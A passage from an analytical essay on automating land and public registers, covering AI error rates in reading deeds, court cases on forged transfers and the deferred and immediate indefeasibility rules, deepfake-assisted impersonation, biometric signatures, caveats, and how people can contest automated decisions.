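In the first test of the whole process, van den Heuvel and colleagues used 196 sketches from a rural area. The new positions were precise to within centimetres where the sketches connected to the old map, but the uncertainty remained large elsewhere. The centimetre figure comes from the statistical calculation rather than a new survey, so it shows how well the old measurements agree with each other, but not whether a fence or wall has moved since.

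Kadaster began producing the new map in 2023. *Cadastral map next*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register (last changed in June 2024), describes a "human on the loop" process, in which people check the result if there are deviations. This seems to involve less checking than the 2021 design, in which a person validated every step. If staff now look only at deviations, a misread number that doesn't conflict with other data could get through. According to the entry, the new map had no legal basis yet, and Kadaster wanted the government to amend the decree on resurveys. Until a new map has legal force, an owner who finds a different boundary on it can't assume that the official one has changed.

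### Tests of AI on deeds and registers

Published figures for AI that reads deeds and registers are scarcer. In *Harnessing AI for Responsible Land Surveying and Administration*, Vos, Florijn and Spanjersberg (2025) describe Kadaster's work on its deed archive, which goes back to 1832. A machine-learning model turns handwriting into text, and a fixed keyword search looks for easements, which are rights over someone else's land, such as a right of way. The three, who work in the field themselves, give no error rate. They report that the text is generally accurate enough for human readers but still contains errors, so a member of staff must review and confirm every result.

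That review may miss some errors. If the model misreads the word "easement", the keyword search finds nothing, and the reviewer has no result to confirm. Staff would find the omission only by reading some of the deeds that the search passed over.

When HM Land Registry reported its clean results for Newham, it did not say how many records its staff had checked or how many mistakes a batch could contain and still pass. Even if staff check 300 random records and find no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. In a register of 25 million records, that would mean about 250,000 wrong entries. To show that fewer than 1 record in 10,000 was wrong, staff would need to check about 30,000 and find no mistakes. These sample sizes are illustrative, and HM Land Registry's own checks may be much larger.

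Published figures are available for a test by Seekr, an AI company, that used financial records instead of deeds. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Seekr asked two language models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. When they saw only the correct statement, Llama-3.3-70B answered 95.0% correctly and Qwen2.5-72B answered 92.5%, or four and six wrong answers respectively. Accuracy fell when Seekr added similar statements from other years. The models could answer from the wrong document even after retrieving the right one.

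The 95.0% result comes from only 80 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 88% and 98%. Both models date from 2024 and are well behind the best current ones. The test is still relevant to land records, which contain many near-identical documents, such as successive mortgages on the same house. If a model copies an amount correctly but from the wrong mortgage, a check for misspelt words or misread digits would not catch the mistake.

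*AI-Searched Public Records Insufficient for Title Decision-Making* (Russo, 2026) covers a study connected with DataTrace, a company that sells title data. The study compared AI-only searches of public records with examinations that also used a title plant, a private index of land documents, and found the AI-only searches insufficient. This is plausible because public indexes can be incomplete, but DataTrace gains if title companies believe they need a private index. Someone without that interest should repeat the comparison before record keepers or insurers rely on the result.

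### Jharkhand's order

Clerks can also fill a digital register with errors. In its order of 10 June 2026 on Bhagat's petition, the Jharkhand High Court observed that landholders had come to it "time and again" because the state's online land records did not match the paper ones and had wrong names, areas and plot numbers. Justice Ananda Sen blamed mistakes and carelessness by data entry operators who worked for outside contractors, and found no evidence that revenue officers had checked their work. The order does not mention AI.

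The court told Bhagat to apply to the circle officer, the local land official, who would have to correct the online entry if the physical records named his family. It also ordered that, across the state, the online register must be a "mirror copy" of the physical registers, including the main one, Register-II. A circle officer must compare each entry, existing or new, with the paper and sign it digitally, and only signed entries may appear online. Officers must correct any discrepancies they find or that landholders report, without waiting for a court order where the law allows it.

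This is a good remedy for copying errors, and it would work equally well if software had done the copying. A named official would be responsible for every entry. But the order makes the paper register the standard, so an officer who signs an exact copy of a wrong paper entry has complied with the order. The signature also creates a presumption that someone has authenticated the entry, which could make an error copied from the paper register look more reliable.

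The workload may be a problem too. In a hypothetical circle with 50,000 entries, spending two minutes on each would take about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year. The Jharkhand Story describes land officers as already overburdened and reliant on subordinate staff. The officers may be tempted to sign in bulk. If they check properly, correct entries could stay offline until they are signed, and landholders would face the same kind of omission that Bajaj took to court.

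### Scattered and repeated errors

Clerks' mistakes tend to be scattered, while software can repeat one mistake wherever the same conditions occur. For example, if 100 clerks copied a million entries and got 1 in 1,000 wrong, they would make 1,000 errors with many different causes, spread across the country. A program reading the same entries might also get 1,000 wrong, but all in one council's records, because it misreads one clerk's handwritten 7s as 1s.

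Suppose a million entries copied from handwritten cards contain 1,000 errors. An auditor who checks 300 random entries has about a 26% chance of finding at least one error, whether clerks or a program made them. If clerks made them, finding one does little to help locate the other 999. But if the program made them by misreading one clerk's handwriting, the auditor can look for that cause, and staff can then reread every card the clerk wrote.

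Repeated errors can do more harm than single slips before anyone notices them. A clerk who misunderstands a benefit rule affects only the cases she handles, but the same mistake in software affects every case that meets the rule's conditions, as it did under Robodebt. The harm may also fall on one group, such as people whose names the software often misspells. And because repeated errors are consistent with each other, they can pass tests that would catch a single slip. If software missed the decimal point in every distance on a Dutch field sketch, the distances would still be consistent, and the plot would be 100 times too long and too wide. Only a comparison with something outside the sketch, such as the national base map, would expose the mistake.

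The contrast between clerks and software has exceptions. A hundred clerks will repeat a mistake if their manual contains it, and a language model may read the same smudged digit differently on two attempts. Errors from a fixed rule are easier to trace than errors from a learned model, since the keeper can list every entry that met the rule's conditions. With a learned model, staff may have to guess what the wrong entries have in common, or reread the documents with a better model and compare the results.

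Officials can trace these errors only if the record keeper has saved the original documents and a log of which software version made each entry. They must also treat a complaint as a possible sign of a wider fault. If software misreads a 7 and the council corrects only the entry for 11 Mill Lane, the owners of other houses wrongly charged because of the same misreading will have to discover it themselves.

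## Forged entries and innocent buyers

Suppose Ann owns a house worth £400,000 and lets it to tenants. A forger poses as Ann, sells the house to Ben and disappears with the money. Ben suspects nothing, and the registry enters him as the owner. A year later he sells the house to Cara, or mortgages it to her for a loan. Then Ann finds out. Ann, Ben and Cara are all honest, but only one of them can own the house, and the others will have to seek compensation.

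Under a deed recording system, a forged deed transfers no ownership, so Ann keeps the house free of any mortgage, just as Craig Adams remained the owner of his house in Raleigh.

Title registration has two other rules for this case. Under immediate indefeasibility, Ann cannot take the house back once Ben has registered, even though his deed was forged. Under deferred indefeasibility, she can take it back while Ben holds it, but not once Cara has bought it honestly from him and registered.

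| Rule | Ben still holds the house | Ben has sold it to Cara | Ben has mortgaged it to Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deed recording | Ann owns it | Ann owns it | Ann owns it, free of the mortgage |
| Deferred indefeasibility | Ann owns it | Cara owns it | Ann owns it, but subject to the mortgage |
| Immediate indefeasibility | Ben owns it | Cara owns it | Ben owns it, subject to the mortgage |

The two registration rules differ only in how they treat Ben. The argument for deferring his protection is that he or his lawyer dealt with the impostor and could have detected the fraud. Cara dealt with the real Ben, whose name was in the register, so she had no fraud to detect. Supporters of the immediate rule answer that Ben also relied on the register, which listed Ann as the owner of the house. They add that registration does little for a buyer who must still worry about forgery afterward.

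### How the courts chose

Teh's 1974 paper *Breskvar v. Wall* traces the deferred rule to *Gibbs v Messer* (1891), an appeal from Victoria to the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for Britain's colonies. Mrs Messer had gone overseas and left her certificate of title with her solicitor, Cresswell. He forged a transfer to a fictitious person, "Hugh Cameron", and registered it. Then, posing as Cameron's agent, he borrowed a large sum from the McIntyres on a forged mortgage. Cresswell had vanished by the time Mrs Messer discovered the fraud.

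The Victorian courts gave her back the land, but still subject to the mortgage. The Privy Council removed the mortgage. Lord Watson reasoned that nobody acquires a valid title by registering a forged deed, although someone who buys honestly from the registered person can. The McIntyres had dealt only with a forger using an invented name, not with a registered owner. If Cameron had been a real person and had signed the mortgage himself, their mortgage would have been valid.

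Lord Watson did not explain how Ben can give Cara a good title if a forged transfer gives Ben nothing, a gap that Teh points out. Later judges disagreed about how far to follow him. In 1924 New Zealand's Court of Appeal preferred the immediate rule by three votes to two. Ten years later the High Court of Australia split evenly over a buyer whose seller's mortgage had come off the register through a forged discharge, so a lower court's order restoring the mortgage stood.

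The Privy Council's *Frazer v Walker* (1967) settled the matter for New Zealand. Mr and Mrs Frazer owned land together. Mrs Frazer forged her husband's signature on a mortgage to the Radomskis, who acted honestly. When nobody repaid the loan, the Radomskis sold the land to Walker. Walker registered his transfer about sixteen months after they registered the mortgage, according to *Indefeasibility of Title*, a note on the case. Mr Frazer asked for his land back and lost. Lord Wilberforce held that once a person is the registered owner, ["no adverse claim (except as specifically admitted) may be brought against him"]. He treated *Gibbs v Messer* as a decision about fictitious owners.

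Walker would probably have kept the land under the deferred rule as well, since he was in the same position as Cara. The decision matters because the Radomskis' mortgage was still good, even though they, like Ben, had taken a forged document straight from the forger.

The High Court of Australia followed in *Breskvar v Wall* (1971). The Breskvars, who owned land in Queensland, secured a loan by giving the lender their certificate of title and a signed transfer with the buyer's name left blank. A stamp duty statute made a blank transfer void. The lender dishonestly filled in the name of Wall, who was party to the fraud, and registered him as owner. Wall sold the land to a company, but the Breskvars found out and lodged a caveat before the company could register.

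The court held that registration had made Wall the owner even though the transfer was void. Because he was party to the fraud, the Breskvars could have taken the land back from him. But he owned it when he sold, so he could give the company a claim to it. Neither the company's claim nor the Breskvars' was registered, and the court preferred the company's because the Breskvars had handed over the documents that let Wall pass as owner.

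This reasoning fills the gap that Teh found. Owning land and being safe from challenge are separate effects of registration, so a registered owner can still be open to challenge. The High Court used this distinction to support the immediate rule, but it also gives the deferred rule a sounder basis. Under the deferred rule, Ben can own the house and sell it while Ann still has the right to undo his ownership.

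Ontario reversed its position on mortgages obtained by fraud within two years. In 2005 its Court of Appeal upheld three mortgages that a wife had obtained over the family home with a forged power of attorney (a document that lets one person act for another). Law Times' *Court looking for middle ground in Lawrence* reported that later that year an impostor posing as Susan Lawrence of Toronto agreed to sell her house for $318,000 to a second impostor, who called himself Thomas Wright. Maple Trust lent the second impostor money, secured by a mortgage on the house. A judge cancelled the transfer but thought the earlier ruling obliged him to uphold the mortgage.

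In *Lawrence v Wright* (2007), the Court of Appeal for Ontario overruled its earlier decision and cancelled the mortgage. The lender, Maple Trust, had argued for the immediate rule. Law Times' *Ruling returns title on home to fraud victim* reports that the court rejected both Lawrence's and the lender's arguments and adopted the deferred rule, which the provincial government had proposed. The court later explained in *Stanbarr Services Limited v. Metropolis Properties Inc* (2018) that a person who acquires land from the party responsible for the fraud has an opportunity to avoid it, while a later buyer does not. Maple Trust's borrower was already the registered owner, so counting entries alone would have put the lender in Cara's position. The court put it in Ben's because the false Wright was one of the fraudsters.

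That approach depends on what counts as an opportunity. Aaron (2008), in *House fraud decision rocks industry*, describes how Paul Reviczky, an 88-year-old landlord in Toronto, lost a rental house to a fraudster who used a forged power of attorney from him to a nonexistent grandson. The buyer was honest and paid $450,000, most of it borrowed from HSBC. He gave up the house, but HSBC argued that it had lent to an innocent registered owner and should keep its $337,500 mortgage. The judge disagreed. The bank knew the house was being sold under a power of attorney and used the same lawyer as the buyer, but neither the bank nor the lawyer checked the document. Reviczky got his house back after about 18 months and more than $30,000 in legal fees.

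The result is fair to Reviczky, but it means Cara's protection depends on what a judge later decides she could have checked. Ontario's legislature had already written a more predictable rule for documents registered from 19 October 2006. Registering a fraudulent document, such as one signed by an impostor or under a forged power of attorney, gives it no effect, but later documents that are not themselves fraudulent remain valid. Under this rule, a lender in HSBC's position would probably keep its mortgage today, because an honest buyer signed it.

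### Whose fraud counts

Immediate indefeasibility does not protect the forger. Torrens statutes make an exception for fraud but usually do not define it, so the courts have had to. The leading test comes from the Privy Council (1905), in a group of New Zealand appeals by the Assets Company. *Fraud Against the Registrar* (Skead and Carruthers, 2014) explains that the fraud must involve actual dishonesty, and that the person challenging the title must connect the fraud to the current registered owner or that owner's agent. The forger's dishonesty does not count against Ben if Ben knew nothing of it.

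Ben also keeps the house under the immediate rule if he was merely careless, even if one phone call would have exposed the impostor. He loses it if he became suspicious and chose not to ask because he was afraid of the answer, which lawyers call wilful blindness. Carelessness and wilful blindness are hard to tell apart when the registered owner is a bank and software reads its applications. Suppose a machine-learning model marks a passport as a probable fake and no employee opens the alert. The established test is dishonesty, which suggests the bank was only careless, but its position would be weaker if it had deliberately sent such alerts to an inbox nobody read.

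An innocent lender can lose its mortgage because of its agent's fraud. In a 2008 New Zealand case, the finance company Dollars & Sense left a borrower, Rodney Nathan, to get his parents' signatures on a mortgage over their property. He forged his mother's. The Supreme Court held that he was acting as the company's agent, and that the company had to bear the consequences because forging a signature was close enough to the task of obtaining one. Skead and Carruthers wonder whether this approach might have changed the outcome of some older cases, including *Frazer v Walker*, where Mrs Frazer arguably obtained the documents for the lenders.

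Australian courts have also found fraud where a lender misled the registry. In a Victorian case of 1984, an employee of a finance company knew that the witness to Mrs De Jager's signature had never seen her sign, but the company lodged the mortgage anyway. The signature was forged. The company did not know that, but it lost its protection because it had presented the mortgage as properly witnessed when it knew otherwise. Skead and Carruthers would drop this separate category of "fraud against the Registrar" and ask only whether the lender defrauded the owner. The same issue could arise on an automated register if a lender ticks a box to confirm an identity check that its staff know never happened.

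In New South Wales, people who received the land as a gift get less protection than honest buyers. Swaab's *Claims made by a person deprived of land title by fraud* explains that the victim can recover land from a person who registered through fraud, and from anyone who took it from that person without being an honest buyer for value. The High Court applied this rule in *Cassegrain* (2015). A husband fraudulently had a company's land transferred to himself and his wife, who was not party to the fraud. He later transferred his half to her for a token sum. She kept the half she had originally received but had to give up the half he had transferred to her.

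A registered owner is also still answerable for their own promises and conduct. *Frazer v Walker* expressly preserved personal claims against a registered owner. In *Bahr v Nicolay* (1988), the High Court of Australia held a registered buyer to his acknowledgement that the earlier owners could buy their land back. Ann could use such a claim if Ben had promised her something or abused her trust. She could not base one on the forgery alone, because then every victim could, and the immediate rule would have no effect.

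Some Australian owners have escaped forged mortgages because of how lenders worded them. A traditional mortgage states the sum lent, so registering it secures that sum against the house even if the forger took the money. An "all moneys" mortgage secures whatever the owner owes under a separate loan agreement. If that agreement is also forged, the owner owes nothing under it, so the mortgage secures nothing, even though it can't be challenged. Victoria's courts disagreed about this until the Supreme Court followed the other states in a 2015 decision described in Maddocks' *Lender's mortgage defeated without knowledge of fraud* (2015). This protection for owners is accidental, and a lender can avoid it by writing the amount into the mortgage.

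### Who should check the seller

O'Connor (2009), in *Immediate indefeasibility for mortgagees*, argues that the immediate rule creates a moral hazard by letting one party take a risk at another's expense. A lender who fails to check that the borrower is the registered owner still gets a valid mortgage. If the borrower was an impostor, the loss falls on the owner or the fund that compensates her.

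In *Agreement in Principle*, a speech introducing a reform bill to the New South Wales parliament, Collier (2009) described an elderly couple whose son and an accomplice impersonated them to borrow $750,000 against their home. The lender charged more than 12.5% a month, which came to over $90,000 in the first month, and seems to have done little beyond establishing that the property was worth over $1 million. The couple learned of the mortgage when the lender moved to sell their home. The fraudsters went to prison, and the state's assurance fund paid out more than $2 million, including the lender's legal costs. Collier said most of the forged mortgages the registry dealt with were for loans of this kind, from lenders of last resort who asked for few documents.

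The usual reply is that identity checks also cost money. If buyers and lenders could lose everything to a good forgery, they might demand more and more proof from honest sellers. Cooper sets out this argument in *Registered Title and the Assurance of Reliability*, where protection on registration is said to discourage checks that are costly, slow and ultimately inconclusive. Cooper rejects it as an explanation of English law, partly because conveyancers' professional duties and the registry's own standards already require them to investigate identity. As a policy argument, it depends on how the cost of further checks compares with the losses they would prevent.

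HM Land Registry identified 86 of the 4,429,092 applications it received in 2024-25 as fraudulent, or about 1 in 51,500. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful fraud costs its victims £200,000 and that an extra check costs £20 and stops four frauds in five. Checking every application would prevent about £3 of loss for each £20 spent. But many applications could never be used to steal a house, and a lender can concentrate on the ones that could, such as a large new loan on a house with no existing mortgage. If fraud became ten times as common, the check would prevent about £31 of loss for each £20 spent and would be worth making on every application.

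Under the immediate rule, a lender has little reason to do this sum, because the lender would not bear the £200,000 loss. Even if the best level of checking is low, lenders will tend to choose a lower one. I think the reply doesn't answer this part of O'Connor's argument.

Three Australian states have made lenders' protection conditional. In Queensland, since November 2005, a lender who fails to take reasonable steps to confirm that the borrower is the registered owner loses the benefit of indefeasibility if the mortgage is forged, and can't claim compensation. In a 2011 case, the Commonwealth Bank conceded that it had not taken those steps, and lost its protection. New South Wales (from November 2011) and Victoria (from September 2014) instead let the registrar decide whether to cancel the mortgage.

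What counts as reasonable has changed. Queensland accepted a points system for identity documents, which Skead and Carruthers criticised because it did not require the lender to meet the borrower. National rules for electronic conveyancing, published in 2014, called for an in-person interview. But Carruthers and Skead (2017) note in *A law for modern times* that the national law did not specify what happens to a careless lender's mortgage, so the position outside those three states was uncertain.

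These statutes apply something close to the deferred rule to lenders, but not to buyers. If Ben pays cash and never asks for identification, he can still keep Ann's house under the immediate rule. After fraudsters overseas sold a Perth man's property without his knowledge, Western Australia tightened its identity checks for transfers as well as mortgages. But a duty to check is weaker when the person who neglects it keeps the land.

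### Better impostors and fewer clerks

Posing as an owner used to require a forged signature, a plausible document and often an accomplice of about the right age. Generative AI (learned models that produce text, images, sound or video) makes most of this easier. It can produce a convincing image of an identity card, imitate a voice from a short recording, and replace a face during a video call. In 2024 the engineering company Arup lost about US$25 million after an employee in Hong Kong mistook AI-generated imitations for colleagues in a video conference. A lawyer who has never met Ann would be easier to deceive than someone who knew the people being imitated.

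HM Land Registry (2025) says landlords and second-home owners are especially vulnerable because they do not live in the property. In one fraud that the department stopped, the owners of a £360,000 bungalow visited it after an automatic alert and found new locks and a For Sale sign. Such a fraudster mainly needs to persuade people at a distance, and synthetic documents and voices help most with that.

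The published totals don't show a surge in fraud so far. HM Land Registry prevented 63 fraudulent registrations in 2025-26. It values the applications it stopped at more than £63 million, compared with property worth more than £59 million the year before. But these totals don't separate AI-assisted frauds from the rest, and they include only detected frauds, so a better forgery is less likely to be counted, at least until the owner discovers it.

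HM Land Registry trains its caseworkers to report an application that "doesn't seem quite right". An automated system with fixed rules can flag such an application only if a programmer anticipated the problem. A name-matching check may even pass a forger who copies Ann's name exactly from the public register, and reject the real Ann if she uses her married name.

Clerks gave only limited protection against forged or void documents. Those in *Gibbs*, *Frazer*, *Breskvar* and *Lawrence* all reached registries run by people, and all were registered. A caseworker sees paperwork and never meets the seller. Software can also detect things that a caseworker can't, especially links between applications handled in different offices. One tip-off about several addresses led HM Land Registry's counter-fraud team to a group of people and companies, some using aliases, whose activities affected 29 applications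 in London and the South East. The principal offender received a ten-year sentence in April 2025. A learned model that compared every new application with earlier ones might find similar links without a tip-off.

The speed of automated registration may matter more than the absence of a clerk. When an application waits for weeks, the true owner has some time to hear of it and object. If software completes both Ben's purchase and his sale to Cara within a day, Ann could gain and lose her right to recover the house under the deferred rule before she hears of either sale.

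### Signing with a face

The main new defence in England and Wales is the qualified electronic signature, the most secure kind of electronic signature now available. A provider first checks the signer's identity using biometrics, such as a facial comparison like the one at a passport gate. The signer then signs electronically, and the provider's system seals the document so that any later change is detectable. The facial comparison normally relies on a machine-learning model, while the seal uses fixed mathematics. HM Land Registry has been ready to accept these signatures since August 2025, and Nationwide Building Society was the first lender to submit a mortgage signed with one.

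A deed signed this way does not need a witness. HM Land Registry considers the method stronger than a witnessed signature, and past cases support that. The witness to Mrs De Jager's signature never saw her sign. Collier described a justice of the peace who witnessed the signatures of two impostors because the fraudster, whom she knew, had introduced them as the owners.

Biometric signatures have weak points too. The first check matters most, because an impostor who passes it gets a signature in Ann's name that looks more convincing than any forgery on paper. Providers look for signs that a live person is in front of the camera, but AI is getting better at imitating faces. The signature also depends on a phone or account that somebody else may control. Many of the forgers in these cases were the owner's relatives, and a son who lives with his parents may be able to use their phones and passports,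 or persuade them to look into a camera without explaining why.

Even a perfect check proves only that a particular person signed, not that she understood the document or that she is the Ann Smith who owns this house rather than another woman of the same name. A fault in one provider's system could also let through many false signatures. These problems don't make paper safer, but a registry should not treat a valid electronic signature as conclusive proof that the owner consented.

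### A rule for automated registers

The deferred rule is the better choice for a register whose checks are automated. When a keeper stops examining individual applications, the people who deal with impostors must do more to catch them, and they will be more careful if they stand to lose the land. The rule also limits the damage when software repeats a mistake. If a faulty identity check let through 200 forged transfers, the owners could recover every house that an innocent buyer had not already sold on. Under the immediate rule, all 200 owners would depend on compensation.

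This conclusion rests on several assumptions, including that Ben can do something to avoid the fraud. A bank can insist on a meeting, call the owner on an independently obtained number or pay for a second identity check. But a family buying its first home relies on its lawyer, who relies on the seller's lawyer, who may have relied on the same signature provider as the registry. If everyone depends on one state-approved check, Ben has little real chance of avoiding the fraud. The argument for making him bear the loss is then much weaker, although that does not by itself show that Ann should bear it.

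Another assumption is that somebody compensates Ben. He may have paid £400,000 and lived in the house for years, and a deferred rule without an indemnity or insurance would shift the loss from one innocent household to another. Compensation need not cover a lender that skipped its identity checks, and Queensland's exclusion of careless lenders is a sensible model.

The deferred rule also depends on Ann having a real chance to act before Cara registers. An automated register could give her that chance by delaying full protection for a buyer when the previous sale was very recent, unless the earlier owner confirms that sale through a separate channel. Honest people who resell quickly would face some delay, but without it, a fast register would often cause owners to lose the right to recover their homes before they learned of the forgery.

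The immediate rule would become more attractive if forgery were very rare and compensation were so prompt and complete that owners hardly minded which remedy they received. It works best where the land is an investment that money can replace. England's rules on correcting the register already give particular weight to who possesses the land, which is one way to treat a family's home differently from a flat its owner has never visited.

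## What a person needs in order to challenge an entry

If a forger sells an owner's house, the deferred rule lets her recover it only until a second, honest buyer registers, so she needs to hear of the sale before then. She also needs standing (the legal right to object) and a way to warn people who might rely on the entry. To win, she needs to be told the reasons for the entry so that she can answer them, and she needs a decision from someone who did not make the entry.

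### Learning of the entry

HM Land Registry runs a free warning service, Property Alert. An owner opens an account and chooses up to ten properties to watch. When somebody applies to change the register for one of them, the Registry sends her a message, and she can question or object to the application. The message does not delay a sale, so the service needs no penalty for misuse.

At the end of March 2026, Property Alert had more than 900,000 active accounts, 14.6% more than a year earlier. The register contains over 27 million titles, so the service would cover about 3% of them if each account monitored one title, and only a third if each monitored ten different titles. At the current rate of growth, reaching one account per title would take about 25 years.

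The alert goes out when the application arrives. HM Land Registry completes nearly half of all applications within a week, so an owner who is on holiday may come back too late to object. When software makes a change within seconds, the person will see the alert only after the change has been made. Maria Jones was alive when software removed her because of another woman's death certificate, and even with an alert she would have had no time to object.

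Property Alert also covers only the register of title, so it would not have alerted the owner of 11 Mill Lane to a debt recorded in the Local Land Charges Register. People on identity registers and benefit rolls often discover a mistake only when an office refuses them a document or stops a payment.

People cannot always enforce a rule that requires officials to notify them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agency's duty, which binds officials through their chain of command, from a right that the affected person can invoke. The study draws on 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right, so a resident who receives no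 notice has no claim under it. This may change, because the state's July 2026 roadmap specifies who should develop the missing protections and by when.

Governments can also withdraw notice requirements. A 2024 US federal memorandum required agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept those for appeals and inventories of AI systems.

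### Standing to object

In England and Wales, almost anyone may object to an application to change the land register. This helps people who never applied for anything, such as an owner whose co-owner tries to remove her. Laws on automated decisions usually protect only the person whom the decision concerns. That clearly includes a refused applicant, but a neighbour whose boundary has moved may have to argue that the decision concerned him. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover the data of dead people, so children who find that software has wrongly removed their late mother from a register can't rely on her data rights.

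Broad standing lets a rival or an angry relative hold up an honest sale. Land law mostly deals with this by testing the objection or penalising people who object without good cause.

Legal standing to challenge an entry is of little use to people who don't know that software has repeated a mistake in their entries. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to act for them, but the body still has to find those people, and only the keeper of the records can easily do that.

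### Caveats and objection entries

Even a justified objection takes time to resolve, and a buyer may rely on the entry in the meantime. The Torrens caveat and the German objection entry are two ways to prevent this.

In New South Wales, a claimant lodges a caveat by filing a form that describes her interest in the land and the facts behind it, with a statutory declaration supporting the claim. The registrar checks the form but not the truth of the claim, records the caveat and notifies the owner. The registrar then cannot register a transaction the caveat forbids unless the claimant consents.

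The owner, or someone trying to register a blocked sale, can start a procedure for the caveat to lapse. Once the claimant receives notice, she has 21 days to get an order from the state's Supreme Court extending the caveat and to lodge that order with the registrar. The judge considers whether there is a serious claim to try and whether keeping the caveat would do more harm than removing it. Without an order, the caveat lapses and the sale can go ahead.

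Because a claimant can lodge a caveat without going to court first, the law discourages abuse in other ways. An ordinary creditor can't lodge one, since a debt alone is not an interest in land. Anyone who lodges a caveat without reasonable cause must compensate people who lose money because of it. After a caveat lapses, the claimant generally can't lodge another on the same facts without the owner's consent or the court's permission.

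A caveat only protects a claim that already exists. Under the immediate rule, Ann has no interest left to protect once an honest buyer has registered a forged transfer, so she would have to act before then.

German law requires evidence earlier but restricts the owner less. Suppose Ben is registered as the owner of Anna's house, although severe dementia made her sale to him void. Under section 899 of the Civil Code, her guardian can ask Ben to consent to an objection entry. If he refuses, the guardian applies to a court for an interim injunction and supports the claim with, for example, a medical report and a sworn statement. The guardian does not have to show that Ben is about to sell. If the court agrees, the land registry enters the objection.

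Ben can still sell the house, but a buyer such as Clara can no longer rely on the register against Anna. If Anna later proves her case, she recovers the house; otherwise, Clara keeps it. The main deterrent is that a person who obtains an injunction that was unjustified from the start must pay for the resulting loss, even if she acted in good faith. Making a false sworn statement is also a crime.

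The caveat is easier to obtain, but it lets a person with a weak claim stop a sale. The objection entry leaves the owner free to deal with anyone willing to take the risk, though few lenders would be. The German approach has another advantage for an automated register, because the registry must enter an objection on its own initiative if it broke the law in making an entry and so made the register wrong. A keeper that discovered a faulty software version could do something similar for every doubtful entry that version had made, without waiting for each owner to complain.

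Outside land law, the nearest equivalent is Article 18 of the GDPR. A person who disputes the accuracy of her data can ask the keeper to restrict its use while the keeper checks it. The exceptions include uses that protect another person's rights or serve an important public interest, and a public body may be able to rely on these exceptions.

### Contestability and recourse

An invented example shows what kind of reasons a challenger needs. Leila Haddad pays cash for Flat 2 in a block and applies to register as its owner. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that her application is genuine, and a fixed rule refuses any application that scores 0.90 or less. Her application scores 0.86, so the rule refuses it.

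She can respond in two ways. Recourse means accepting the refusal as correct and changing something so that a later application succeeds. Contestability concerns her ability to get the refusal reversed because it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give contestability a formal definition, which depends on comparing three decisions:

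- The normatively correct decision matches the fact that the office wants to know. Let y be 1 if Leila's application is genuine and 0 if it is not. The correct decision is then d\* = y.
- The epistemically correct decision is the best one available from a given set of facts, x. If p(x) is the true probability that an application with those facts is genuine and τ is the threshold, then d(x) = 1 when p(x) > τ, and otherwise 0.
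- The actual decision, d̂(x̃), uses the model's estimate, p̂, and the facts on file, x̃. Either may be wrong. Here p̂(x̃) = 0.86 and τ = 0.90, so d̂(x̃) = 0.

A decision is normatively contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d\*, and epistemically contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x). The refusal of an honest applicant can therefore be normatively contestable even though the office followed the evidence it had. Under both definitions, a decision is judged by the office's own aims and threshold, so someone who thinks the 0.90 threshold is unfair needs a different argument.

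### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose the office sends Leila a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have produced a different result. The office tells her that her application would have succeeded if she had bought the flat with a mortgage, because the model would then have given it 0.93. This is true and gives Leila nothing to rebut, since she did pay cash. It is advice for recourse instead, and it is poor advice because she would have to take out a loan she doesn't need.

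Now suppose the office sends Leila the rule and evidence it used. The rule is the 0.90 threshold. The evidence is that she paid cash, the seller lives abroad, and somebody reported a fraud at the flat in 2019. Leila obtains the report and finds that it concerns Flat 12, not hers. When the office removes it and runs the model again, her application scores 0.95 and passes.

She won by correcting a fact, and did not need to understand how the model weighed it. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, the input x̃ was wrong. Under one of their theorems, a decision is epistemically contestable if the model's decisions are epistemically correct and the person proves that her true facts would have reversed the result. It is a strong assumption that the model is correct, but the office can hardly reject it after relying on the model to refuse her.

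Leila would have benefited from another true counterfactual, that her application would have succeeded without the fraud report. Huang and Grote (2026) stress in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision. Software usually looks for the smallest change that would reverse the result, but that change may be useless to someone contesting the decision. An office that wants to avoid a dispute could also choose the counterfactual least likely to expose a mistake.

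Their example is Aisha, a mortgage applicant whom a bank refuses because its records overstate her debts compared with her income. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the error, but nothing guarantees that she would receive it. They conclude that the bank should simply ask her to confirm that its record is correct and up to date. This advice suits the keepers of land, identity and benefit records even better, because most of those records consist of facts that the person affected could check.

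Counterfactuals are more useful for exposing discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, she may need no further evidence to demand a review. But the office would have to test combinations as well as single characteristics, because a model might favour white men without favouring all white people or all men. Five characteristics produce 31 combinations to test.

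### What explanations can prove

Freiesleben and colleagues also tested whether common explanation methods can show that a particular decision is wrong. They paired each method with an intuition a person might reasonably have and assumed the intuition was correct.

One intuition is that very similar people should receive the same decision. On that view, if a counterfactual shows two nearly identical applicants with different results, at least one result must be wrong. The wrong result could be the other applicant's acceptance, so the conflict proves only that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere close to the person's case. Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model's answer rarely changes, supports the same conclusion. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, supports the even weaker conclusion that one of the model's probability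 estimates nearby is wrong.

They then identify kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. Incorrect facts, as in Leila's case, are the most straightforward. Another is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the office trains 100 models by the same process, with equally good results, and 70 would refuse Leila while 30 would accept her. If refusal is epistemically correct, 30% of the models are wrong, and if acceptance is correct, 70% are. Assuming her facts are right, a model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The general result is:

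P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

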